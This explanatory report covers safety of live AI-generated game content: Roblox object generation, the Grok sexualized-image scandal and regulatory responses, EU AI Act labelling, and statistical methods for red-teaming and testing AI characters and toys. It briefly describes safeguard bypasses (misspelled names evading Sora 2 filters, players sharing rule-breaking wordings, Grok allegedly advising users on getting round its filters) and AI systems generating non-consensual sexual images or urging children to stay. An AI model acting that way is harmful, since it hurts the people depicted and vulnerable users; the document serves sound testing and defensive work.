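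In February, Roblox (2026) announced a test version of what it calls 4D generation, which makes working objects. A player can ask for a car, get in and drive it. A ruleset called a schema specifies which parts the model should make. Roblox started with two schemas. Car-5 produces a body and four separate wheels, and Body-1 produces any object made of a single piece. The system then adjusts scripts to the object's size so that the wheels turn properly.

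A generated car can pass every image check and still let a player disrupt the game. The player can ram others with it, park it across the only door, or ask for one so large that nobody can get past. Image checks can also only partly enforce Roblox's limits on generated weapons, because a banana that fires bullets would look harmless and a check might flag a pistol that does nothing.

The game's code is a better place to control how an object behaves. A developer can cap an object's size and speed, decide whether it can push or injure anyone, and limit how many each player creates. They could also run each new object for a few seconds in a closed copy of the game and reject it if it breaks a limit. As with structured output, these limits hold whatever the player types.

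This is manageable with two schemas. But players of Wish Master, a Roblox game that grants wishes, made more than 160,000 objects during early access. Its developer, Laksh, said players asked for things that didn't exist or phrased wishes in unexpected ways. Roblox expects to add schemas covering thousands of objects and eventually to let creators generate whole scenes, including code. Developers would then have to check new behavior as well as new shapes.

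Roblox is also researching "real-time dreaming", which uses models that generate a game world during play. There is never a finished world for a filter to inspect. At 24 frames a second, a filter would have about 42 milliseconds to check each frame unless the developer delayed the picture or skipped some frames.

### The Grok image scandal

The largest known failure of live image generation involved ordinary photographs altered by Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence). Users can ask Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, to edit pictures. Newswav dates this feature to 29 December 2025.

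Users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Some of the women were famous, and others appeared to be everyday users of X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes one edit that turned a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini.

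#### How many images

Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of them, one to find women and another to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

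The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help analyze a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classed 12,995 as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to about 4.6 million images gives about three million sexualized images. CCDH's total is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

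The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, overstates the evidence by calling these "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's definition of sexualized included swimwear, so some of the images may not have met a legal definition of abuse material.

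A smaller study by the research group AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% contained people in "minimal attire". The three studies used different methods, but all found that this was a common use of Grok.

They also suggest that X could have caught much of it. If a newspaper could sort half a million images with two models and some manual checking, X could have run a similar check before Grok posted them. Hash matching would have helped little because nearly all the images were new.

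#### The order of restrictions

X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, on 8 January (Conger and colleagues) or 9 January (Newswav). This reduced the number of images but did not restrict what paying users could make. Virginia later alleged in a lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable" (quoted in Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

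On 14 January, X began blocking users, including paying ones, from making edits that undress people. Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private. A developer needs to put the same filter on every route to a model, or users will move to the one without it.

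Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, and Engadget reports that deleted images remained available through direct links.

Problems continued for months. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualized images after users said the people shown had not consented. Checking the requests could have caught these cases. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

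#### What regulators did

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. These bans were the quickest way to put pressure on the company behind it. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) notes that later safety measures led some countries to lift their bans.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding. By then Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and planned another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the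 standalone Grok service for generating illegal images, because the law did not cover it.

In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had broken privacy law and launched the tool without proper safeguards. The commissioner recommended suspending the tool until those safeguards were in place. The companies disputed the findings, and JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) explains that the commissioner could not force them to comply.

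The European Commission's investigation was still pending on 3 December. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Self-assessment is a poor safeguard if a company can leave out the product causing the problem.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws over Grok's generation of non-consensual sexual images. Virginia alleges that Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Such instructions would have weakened any caution the model had learned in training. The company says it tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. But the lawsuits allege that Grok can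 still make such images and even advises users on getting around its filters, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

### Copyrighted characters and real people's likenesses

A filter can compare a name with a list, but resemblance is harder to detect because no single feature makes a character recognizable. A mustache or a red cap alone doesn't make a plumber look like Mario. But a model trained on thousands of pictures of Mario may draw him when a user asks for a cheerful plumber in a red cap and blue overalls, even if the user didn't want Mario.

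OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 had this weakness. After users made many videos of famous characters in autumn 2025, OpenAI tightened its filters. The news site 404 Media then found that Sora 2 blocked a request for gameplay from Nintendo's Animal Crossing but produced a close imitation when the request used "crossing aminal" instead. Scrambling a well-known streamer's name also got around the block on real people.

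Checking the finished video for resemblance to protected characters would have been a better defense, but it requires reference pictures of every such character. It also requires a similarity threshold that catches slightly altered copies without blocking generic wizards and talking mice.

Private people are even harder to protect, since no list contains their names or faces. Users who upload a photograph also don't need to type a name. Face matching might have flagged the celebrities recognizable in the Grok images, including Taylor Swift and Kamala Harris, but it would not have protected a schoolgirl whose selfie someone had copied. For most games, the safest choice is not to accept photographs.

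### Labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark what it generates. The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the substance of these duties alone, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The main ones for live-generated content are now in force:

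| Duty | Who must do it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious | The provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | The provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | The deployer | 2 August 2026 |

In the Act, a provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so the term can include a game studio as well as the company that supplies its model. A deployer uses the system professionally. If a deepfake is obviously fictional or artistic, the deployer can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

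Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Companies don't have to label content they published before the duties applied.

The Act also requires deployers to disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Usercentrics, which sells compliance software, points to an exemption for text that a person has reviewed before publication. The exemption wouldn't cover a live news character, because nobody reviews its lines first. The Act is less clear about 3D objects, which aren't on its list of content that providers must mark.

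A label helps when people might mistake a generated picture for a real one. It would have done little for the women in Grok's images, because Grok posted the images from its own account and anyone could see where they came from. The 2026 amendment therefore also bans AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December. Usercentrics advises providers of general-purpose image and video generators to assess foreseeable misuse and their safeguards against it.

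## Testing before release when outputs cannot be listed

An AI character may answer the same question differently next time, and nobody can list everything it might say, so testers learn very little from one good reply. They have to hold many conversations with the finished product and estimate from them how often it fails.

Research on game characters gives developers little help with testing before release. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers on AI characters and similar agents. Only two of the systems had guardrails that operated during play, and nobody had tested how the one built for children handled hostile users. Player studies typically involved 25 to 30 people, often students from one place, and 16 of the papers did not compare their system with anything else. Developers can borrow better methods from tests of companion chatbots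 and business software.

### Turning a policy into test cases

Testing also starts from the policy a developer writes for a safety classifier. A rule such as "no hateful content" is too broad to test directly, so the developer has to break it into specific failures. In a game, for example, a guard at the city gates might insult an ethnic group, agree with a player who does, or repeat a slur the player has just used.

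In *CompanionSafe*, a paper on companion chatbots, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to break 13 categories of harm into 135 specific behaviors, then reviewed every behavior by hand.

The test also needs to include requests that the product should accept, because a guard who refused to discuss anything would pass every test for hateful speech. The developer should count how often the guard refuses ordinary questions about swords or executions.

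IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator, suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. These are enough prompts to find common faults but far too few to find rare ones. The kit also recommends repeating tests, since replies vary, and setting the pass mark beforehand so that nobody can change it after seeing the results. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, the pass mark should be zero failures.

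### Simulated players

A second language model can play the part of the player, which lets a developer run thousands of conversations overnight. It needs a profile to follow, and a game needs at least these kinds:

- An ordinary player wants to get through the gates and asks the guard about the castle.
- A careless player makes typing errors, changes the subject, gives out personal details and asks the guard about a rash.
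- A hostile player wants the guard to say something vile and keeps trying.

Liao and colleagues built their profiles from 23 attributes, such as age, mood and financial situation. Combining these produced 39,000 candidates, and a model removed contradictory ones, such as a married schoolchild. The researchers sampled 100 profiles for each category of harm, 1,300 in all, and had a model write a suitable companion and situation for each. The chatbot under test received only its character description and the conversation, and no hint of which behavior the researchers were looking for.

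A model simulating a hostile user may itself refuse to continue. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes choosing a simulator partly because it stayed in character on sensitive subjects. Liao and colleagues left out conversations that their simulator's safety filter had cut short. If those tend to be the most hostile conversations, leaving them out makes a product look safer than it is.

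Results also depend on the kind of player the simulator imitates. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI narrators in interactive stories based on 100 film plots. They checked whether the narrator contradicted the story or ignored the player, not whether it said anything harmful. GPT-4o-mini lasted an average of 22 turns against a simulated player who tried to break the story, and 46 with a cooperative one.

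Cooperation reduced some faults much more than others. The share of stories in which the narrator broke a plot rule fell from 26% to 9%, but the share in which it contradicted an established fact fell only from 60% to 56%. A developer should report results for each profile separately, because an average would hide the faults that ordinary players encounter without trying.

### Long conversations

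Liao and colleagues tested each of ten models in conversations of one, three, five and seven exchanges. The table shows how often the companion did what the simulated user tried to provoke.

| Model | One exchange | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9.0% | 20.1% | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
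| Average of all ten | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran Fortnite's characters in April. These figures don't show how often those characters failed in the game, because the simulated users deliberately pressured the models, which ran without Epic's filters. In the seven-exchange conversations, 84% of the failures began after the first reply, so developers shouldn't test only single exchanges.

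Much of the increase in failures may come from the models having more chances to fail in longer conversations, so they did not necessarily become less careful as the conversations went on. About 4.6% of the seven-exchange conversations failed at the first reply. (The single-exchange figure is higher, perhaps because the simulated user had only one chance.) If every later reply had carried the same risk, about 28% of the conversations would have failed by the seventh, which matches the result.

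*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing a persona were more likely to comply with unsafe requests at first, but refused more of them as the conversation continued. In conversations that focused on the persona, they also came to refuse harmless requests more often. A developer needs to track both trends in test sessions as long as those real players will have.

If a character remembers players, the developer should test the memory too. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes a simple test in which the developer sends the same harmful requests with and without harmless memories from earlier sessions and compares the replies.

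### What human testers add

Tests with simulated players mostly cover failures that somebody thought to describe. Human red teams can find others, including sarcasm and coded insults that a model might not recognize. IMDA recommends choosing the team to suit the purpose, drawing on specialists in a particular harm, people who understand how models fail, or ordinary users. A game studio should probably include some of the game's fans, who will know which jokes and rivalries players are likely to bring up.

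The team should test in the languages players will use. IMDA ran a red-teaming exercise across nine Asian countries in late 2024 and found that cultural bias was fairly common even in everyday use. Early observations from a later exercise suggest that guardrails may be easier to bypass in languages with less training data (IMDA, *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations*, 2026).

Software can do some of this work by writing a message, scoring the reply and adjusting the next message. The testing firm Prism Eval used this method to check Changi Airport's customer service chatbot for six kinds of failure, including hate and misinformation.

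A red team's success rate gives almost no indication of how often ordinary players will see a bad reply. If five testers get the guard to use slurs 12 times in a day, the developer knows that the guard can be provoked, but not how many players will try. IMDA suggests recording how many turns it takes to get an unsafe reply, which a developer can compare between versions. IMDA also advises limiting how long testers work with distressing material.

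### Grading the replies

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of test replies, so developers usually have another model grade them. The grader receives the conversation and a description of the failure to look for. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), the grader judges every turn of a 20-turn conversation separately, which helps developers find where a conversation went wrong.

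People then have to check the grader. Researchers often measure agreement with a score called kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Claude Sonnet 5, the grader Liao and colleagues chose, scored 0.95 against human labels. In *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), human raters judging the safety of role-play conversations scored 0.68 against one another. The two studies used different conversations, so these scores don't show that a model grades better than people. Liao and colleagues' grader may have had an easier job, since it looked for one specific behavior in each conversation.

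Two graders can also agree about most faults but disagree about what passes. When Ma and colleagues tested the same narrator model with three graders, the graders found factual contradictions in 60%, 64% and 67% of the stories. But two of the graders each found no faults in 5 stories out of 100, while the third found faults in every story. Human experts who reviewed 100 of the final results disputed only four. A developer who switches to a stricter grader between versions may wrongly conclude that the product has become worse.

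A grader's high agreement with human labels can be meaningless when bad replies are rare. If 1 reply in 10,000 is bad, a grader that approves everything is right 99.99% of the time. To measure the grader's miss rate, the developer needs a collection of replies that people have labelled as bad, and the bad replies that the red team elicited are a good source. The collection needs to be fairly large. If a grader missed 10 of 50 bad replies, the best estimate of its miss rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 34%.

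The grader should be a different model from the product's filter. If they are the same model, the grader will probably miss the same unsafe replies that the filter misses, and the test will not count them as failures.

### Fixing faults and testing again

Once a test finds a bad reply, the developer has to work out which part of the product let it through. IMDA recommends testing parts separately, or running the product with and without one of them. For example, if the guard's filter catches the reply when tested alone, the game may be releasing speech before the filter finishes.

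If a developer fixed a failure by blocking the exact sentence that caused it, the old test would pass but a slightly different sentence would still get through. Developers should keep the old cases to check that the fault doesn't return, but measure improvement with new ones. These should include harmless requests, to check that the system hasn't just started refusing more of everything, which is the easiest way to stop bad replies.

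### What a clean result shows

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and the product fails none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here is what the bound means for the hypothetical game from the first section, whose characters give 1,000,000 replies a day.

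| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad replies a day that the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number may be much lower than the bound. But even a product that gave 100 bad replies a day, or 1 in 10,000, would have a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure.

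Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 given in a footnote in IMDA's kit. Testing with 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The grader's mistakes increase the number of tests needed. To show that fewer than 1 reply in 100,000 is bad, a developer with a perfect grader would need 300,000 clean tests. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the developer needs 375,000. If it misses 34%, the top of the plausible range in the earlier example, the number rises to about 455,000.

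Replies from the same conversation aren't independent, either. If the guard stays polite for ten replies, he is more likely to stay polite for the eleventh. So a developer who collects 20 replies from each of 15,000 conversations is safer counting the conversations than the 300,000 replies. If no conversation contains a bad reply, the developer could say that fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations would contain one, provided the simulated players behave like real ones.

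Repeating a test until it passes also makes the bound misleading. The product with 100 bad replies a day would have about a 75% chance of getting through at least one of three 10,000-test batches with no failures. The developer should report every batch, including those that failed. One failure in a batch raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. With 10,000 tests, that means up to about 470 bad replies a day.

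### Why real players differ from the tests

The 3/*n* bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. Epic said it had tested its Darth Vader character thoroughly before players got it to use slurs.

Players learn from one another, unlike simulated players that run separately. Mian and colleagues cite a study of Vaudeville, a mystery game with AI characters, in which players found and shared ways to make the characters break their rules.

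An extremely rare failure can quickly become common if users share the wording that triggers it. Suppose a certain wording makes the guard use a slur half the time but would appear in only one in ten million test messages. A test of 10,000 messages would almost certainly miss it. If someone posted the wording in a video and 1,000 viewers tried it once each, the guard would use about 500 slurs, more than the daily maximum of 300 bad replies estimated from the clean test.

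Real players may also be younger than the simulated ones, write in a different language, or ask about something that happened after the test. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conversations may be less varied than real ones. A small public trial gives the developer some real messages to test with, but the people who join may be more patient and better behaved than the general public.

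A clean test result applies only to the model, persona and filter the developer tested, so replacing any of them requires new tests.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A tester who sends a message once learns only whether that one reply was good. Sending it thousands of times shows how often it causes a failure, which might be never for one message and once in a thousand attempts for another.

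Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet happened. They looked at the messages most likely to cause a failure and found that the probability for the worst one rises in a fairly regular way as the number of messages grows:

−log Q(*n*) ≈ C × *n*⁻ᵏ

Q(*n*) is roughly the highest failure probability among *n* messages. The researchers estimated C and *k* from the ten messages with the highest failure probabilities in a test, then used the formula to predict Q for a much larger number of messages.

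Suppose a developer tests 1,000 messages to the guard. The worst causes a failure once in 1,000 attempts (10⁻³), and the tenth worst, which represents the worst in a typical hundred, once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrank by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of messages grew tenfold. The formula assumes that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

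| Number of messages | Failure probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 50 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 18 | Forecast |

If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 messages once, the guard would almost certainly have passed. But according to the forecast, a day's million messages will probably include one that makes him fail about 5% of the time, and a player who finds it can keep using it.

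Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict how likely the worst of 90,000 was to produce a harmful reply, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. When they used 1,000 requests to predict the chance of at least one harmful reply in a whole deployment, the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 20. With errors this large, the method is more useful for warning of a risk than for estimating it precisely.

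Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition can also be expensive, because it takes tens of thousands of attempts for each message. In most of their experiments, the researchers instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply from the model's word probabilities, which a studio renting a model may not be able to see. This calculation also covers only one of the many ways a model can fail.

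*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to measure the risk from a single message. The researchers alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version that fails more often, collect its replies, and correct for the difference between the two versions. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are bad, and each bad reply is 1,000 times as likely to come from that version as from the real one. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched estimates from repeatedly sampling the real model, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

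A studio that rents its model would have to ask the provider to run this test, because it requires access to the model's internals.

Neither method solves the problem of unusual players. Jones and colleagues assume that test messages resemble the ones people will send later, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

### Testing programs for finished products

Model providers test their models, but those tests don't cover the persona, filter and code that a game character adds. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* makes the same point about business applications, which have more places to fail because companies connect the model to their own data and systems. In February 2025 the foundation, a nonprofit owned by IMDA, began a pilot that paired 17 organizations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

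The pilot found that risks often depend on the industry, language and culture in which people use a product, according to TechNode Global. A general test can therefore miss the most important risks. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organizers also found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. For a game, those experts would include the writers, who can judge whether a cruel line suits the villain or goes too far.

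A successor has been running since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview* requires participating testing firms to be able to distinguish testing an application from testing its underlying model.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, runs a safety test called AILuminate. A set of grading models gives each system an overall grade and one for each type of hazard. The French-language results cover complete AI systems as well as bare models, which have no filters. Two small bare models, Google's Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini, received a "Good" grade. A draft companion benchmark measures how much a system's safety drops when someone tries to bypass its safeguards.

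A developer could use these grades to choose a model, but they don't show how it will behave when told to play a foul-mouthed pirate. MLCommons also says it left systems from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia out of the published results, though they met its criteria, because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked it not to publish.

### Whether a test can justify a release

IMDA treats testing as a basis for deciding whether an application is ready. The developer sets a pass mark, runs the tests, and either releases the application or fixes it. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses to prompts that try to provoke bad ones. IMDA reasons that most users are harmless and no application can resist every attack. But a single failure on a high-stakes subject requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

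Mian and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that standard quality testing does not work on outputs that differ every time, and that a studio can't guarantee a content rating for a character that can say almost anything. IMDA partly agrees, acknowledging that an application with no failures when tested for known illegal content may still produce such content in unusual cases.

The answer probably depends on how much harm one failure does. If the guard sometimes calls a player an idiot, the developer can tolerate ten such replies a day, and 300,000 clean tests are achievable with simulated players. If the failure is a sexual remark to a child, the developer might want no more than one a week, or 1 in 7 million replies. Showing that would take 21 million clean tests, and the result would still depend on simulated players behaving like real ones. For failures this serious, the developer needs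 stronger limits on what the product can do or who can use it, and should leave the feature out if those aren't available.

Tests are much more useful for blocking a release than for approving one, because a single serious failure shows that a product isn't ready. They are also useful for comparing versions. If the old guard fails in 40 of 10,000 hostile conversations and the new one fails in 12 of a fresh 10,000 from the same simulator, the new one is almost certainly better at resisting that kind of pressure, though neither figure predicts what real players will see.

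A developer can also release the product to a few players first. If only 1% of the hypothetical game's players could talk to the characters, the game would generate 10,000 replies a day. The highest failure rate consistent with 10,000 clean tests would then produce three bad replies a day instead of 300. Epic and Krafton both began with limited releases. With the first players' permission, the developer can add what they say to the test cases and rerun the tests before letting in more people.

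## Protecting children and people in distress

Most safety classifiers judge the words of a reply, but its harm can depend on who reads it. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* describes a lawsuit over a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from Game of Thrones. The suit alleges that the chatbot urged a suicidal teenager to "come home", and that he killed himself seconds later. A filter that received only that reply would have had no reason to block it, because the words would be affectionate in almost any other conversation.

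Ordinary game dialogue can also harm children and people in distress. If a player tells the guard at the city gates, "Nobody would notice if I disappeared," the guard might answer, "Then go, and trouble us no more." "Tell no one of this" is a normal way to start a quest, but a six-year-old who thinks of the character as a friend may take it as a reason to keep secrets from a parent. A monk who praises fasting could encourage a player with an eating disorder to eat less.

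A filter that checks the last few turns might catch the guard's reply. It probably won't catch the other two unless it also has the player's age or some information about their health, which may never come up in the conversation. The developer can collect more information about players, which reduces their privacy, or apply stricter rules to everyone and block some fiction that is harmless to most of them.

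### Safeguards in long conversations

In an August 2025 blog post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

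The tests in the previous section did not clearly show the same decline. Liao and colleagues' results could be due to more chances to fail, and *Persistent Personas?* found that refusals increased. The decline OpenAI described probably varies a lot between models, so developers need to measure it in their own product.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. This suggests training can fix much of the problem, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on large models, and toys and games often use smaller or older ones.

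### Tests of AI toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys in 2025: a teddy bear called Kumma, a robot called Miko 3, Little Learners' Robot MINI, and Curio's Grok, a toy rocket unrelated to Musk's chatbot. Companies market such toys for children aged 3 to 12. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), testers asked the toys about dangerous household objects and sexual topics, and said that they had to leave. Some toys gave advice on where to find matches or knives, and two sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving.

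Kumma, made by FoloToy, performed worst. According to The National (2025), it explained how to light a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations longer than ten minutes. Murray and colleagues also describe a toy that introduced sexual ideas the testers had not brought up, so the testers did not prompt every failure. Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids* reports problems with three of the toys in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, a normal length for a child's play.

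A day after the report came out, OpenAI, whose model Kumma used, suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear and carried out a safety audit. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that Kumma was back on sale by December and no longer explained matches or sexual practices when PIRG retested it. A model provider can evidently get a toy fixed within weeks, at least when a report has embarrassed both companies.

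Other toys had similar faults. Particle's *Expanded Tests Find AI Toys Deliver Sexual Content, Dangerous Instructions* summarizes tests that PIRG and NBC News ran on five toys that December. During long conversations, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny moved from child-friendly chat to discussing sexual practices. Miiloo, a plush toy from Miriat, gave detailed instructions for lighting matches and sharpening knives. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* assessed the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 and rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable".

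PIRG's follow-up in March 2026 looked at how AI models meant for adults get into toys. In *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's policies describe as unsuitable for young children. Major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, and PIRG's researchers built teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes. Park (2026), the group's president, argues that AI companies shouldn't leave child safety to toy makers nobody knows anything about.

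These tests were small, and the published summaries don't give a failure rate for any toy, but they show that several products marketed for young children failed on subjects any tester would think to try.

### Age checks and parental permission

Developers can use a stricter filter for children or block them from the feature, as Roblox does with its over-18 label for extended interaction, but both measures depend on knowing a player's age, which is hard to establish reliably.

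California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operating systems to collect an age range when someone sets up an account and pass it to apps. According to the law firm Miller Nash, the ranges are under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, and adult. Reason Foundation's *Examining California’s new tech-related laws* explains that parents declare a child's age during setup, so nobody has to show identification. This protects privacy and costs a small studio very little. But a child who borrows a parent's tablet will look like an adult, and a parent can enter the wrong age.

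Epic requires parental permission before children can talk to Fortnite's AI characters, so an adult makes the decision. This safeguard works only if companies ask for permission. In a March letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) cited PIRG's finding that some toys collected children's data without the consent that federal law requires. The value of permission also depends on what the parent knows. Someone who bought Kumma in October 2025 had no easy way to find out what it would discuss after ten minutes of conversation.

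### Time limits and memory

Suppose a character gives two replies a minute and 1 in 10,000 is bad. A one-hour conversation has about a 1.2% chance of including a bad reply, and a four-hour conversation about 4.7%. Four separate one-hour conversations carry the same total risk as the long one. A limit on each session therefore helps only if the player talks less overall, or if bad replies become more frequent as a conversation gets longer. A daily limit is more dependable because it caps the player's total time.

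Neither limit would have done much to prevent Kumma's failures, which occurred well within an hour. Time limits are better suited to keeping a child from becoming dependent on a character and neglecting other people.

Clearing a character's memory makes it harder for the character to pose as a close friend, but it also removes evidence that a player may be in distress. If a player told the guard on Monday that he wanted to die, a filter that sees only Tuesday's conversation can't take that into account. A developer could keep a short-lived safety flag that the filter can read but the character can't. The flag would be sensitive health information, so the developer would need to limit who can see it and delete it promptly.

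### Detecting a crisis and referring someone to help

When a player seems to be in danger, the game should respond outside the fiction. A classifier would check the player's recent messages for signs of suicidal thinking. If it found any, the game would pause the guard and show a message that a person wrote in advance, with a helpline for the player's country. This is one of the few live situations in which a developer can replace the model's words with text someone has reviewed.

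OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a game that received a million messages a day would get about 500 such messages, though people probably confide in game characters less often. A classifier that caught 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 450, along with about 1,000 harmless messages. The false-positive rate could be much higher in a game, since players say things like "just kill me" when they lose.

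Sending a thousand unnecessary helpline messages a day is acceptable if it means reaching 450 people. The threshold for alerting a parent should be higher, because a thousand mistaken warnings would not be acceptable and for some children a warning could be dangerous. Preferably, a stronger model or a trained person would also check each case before a parent is alerted.

There is some evidence that training improves a model's own response. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's October 2025 model responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. These figures measure the replies, not whether more people called a helpline or were safer afterwards, which is much harder to find out.

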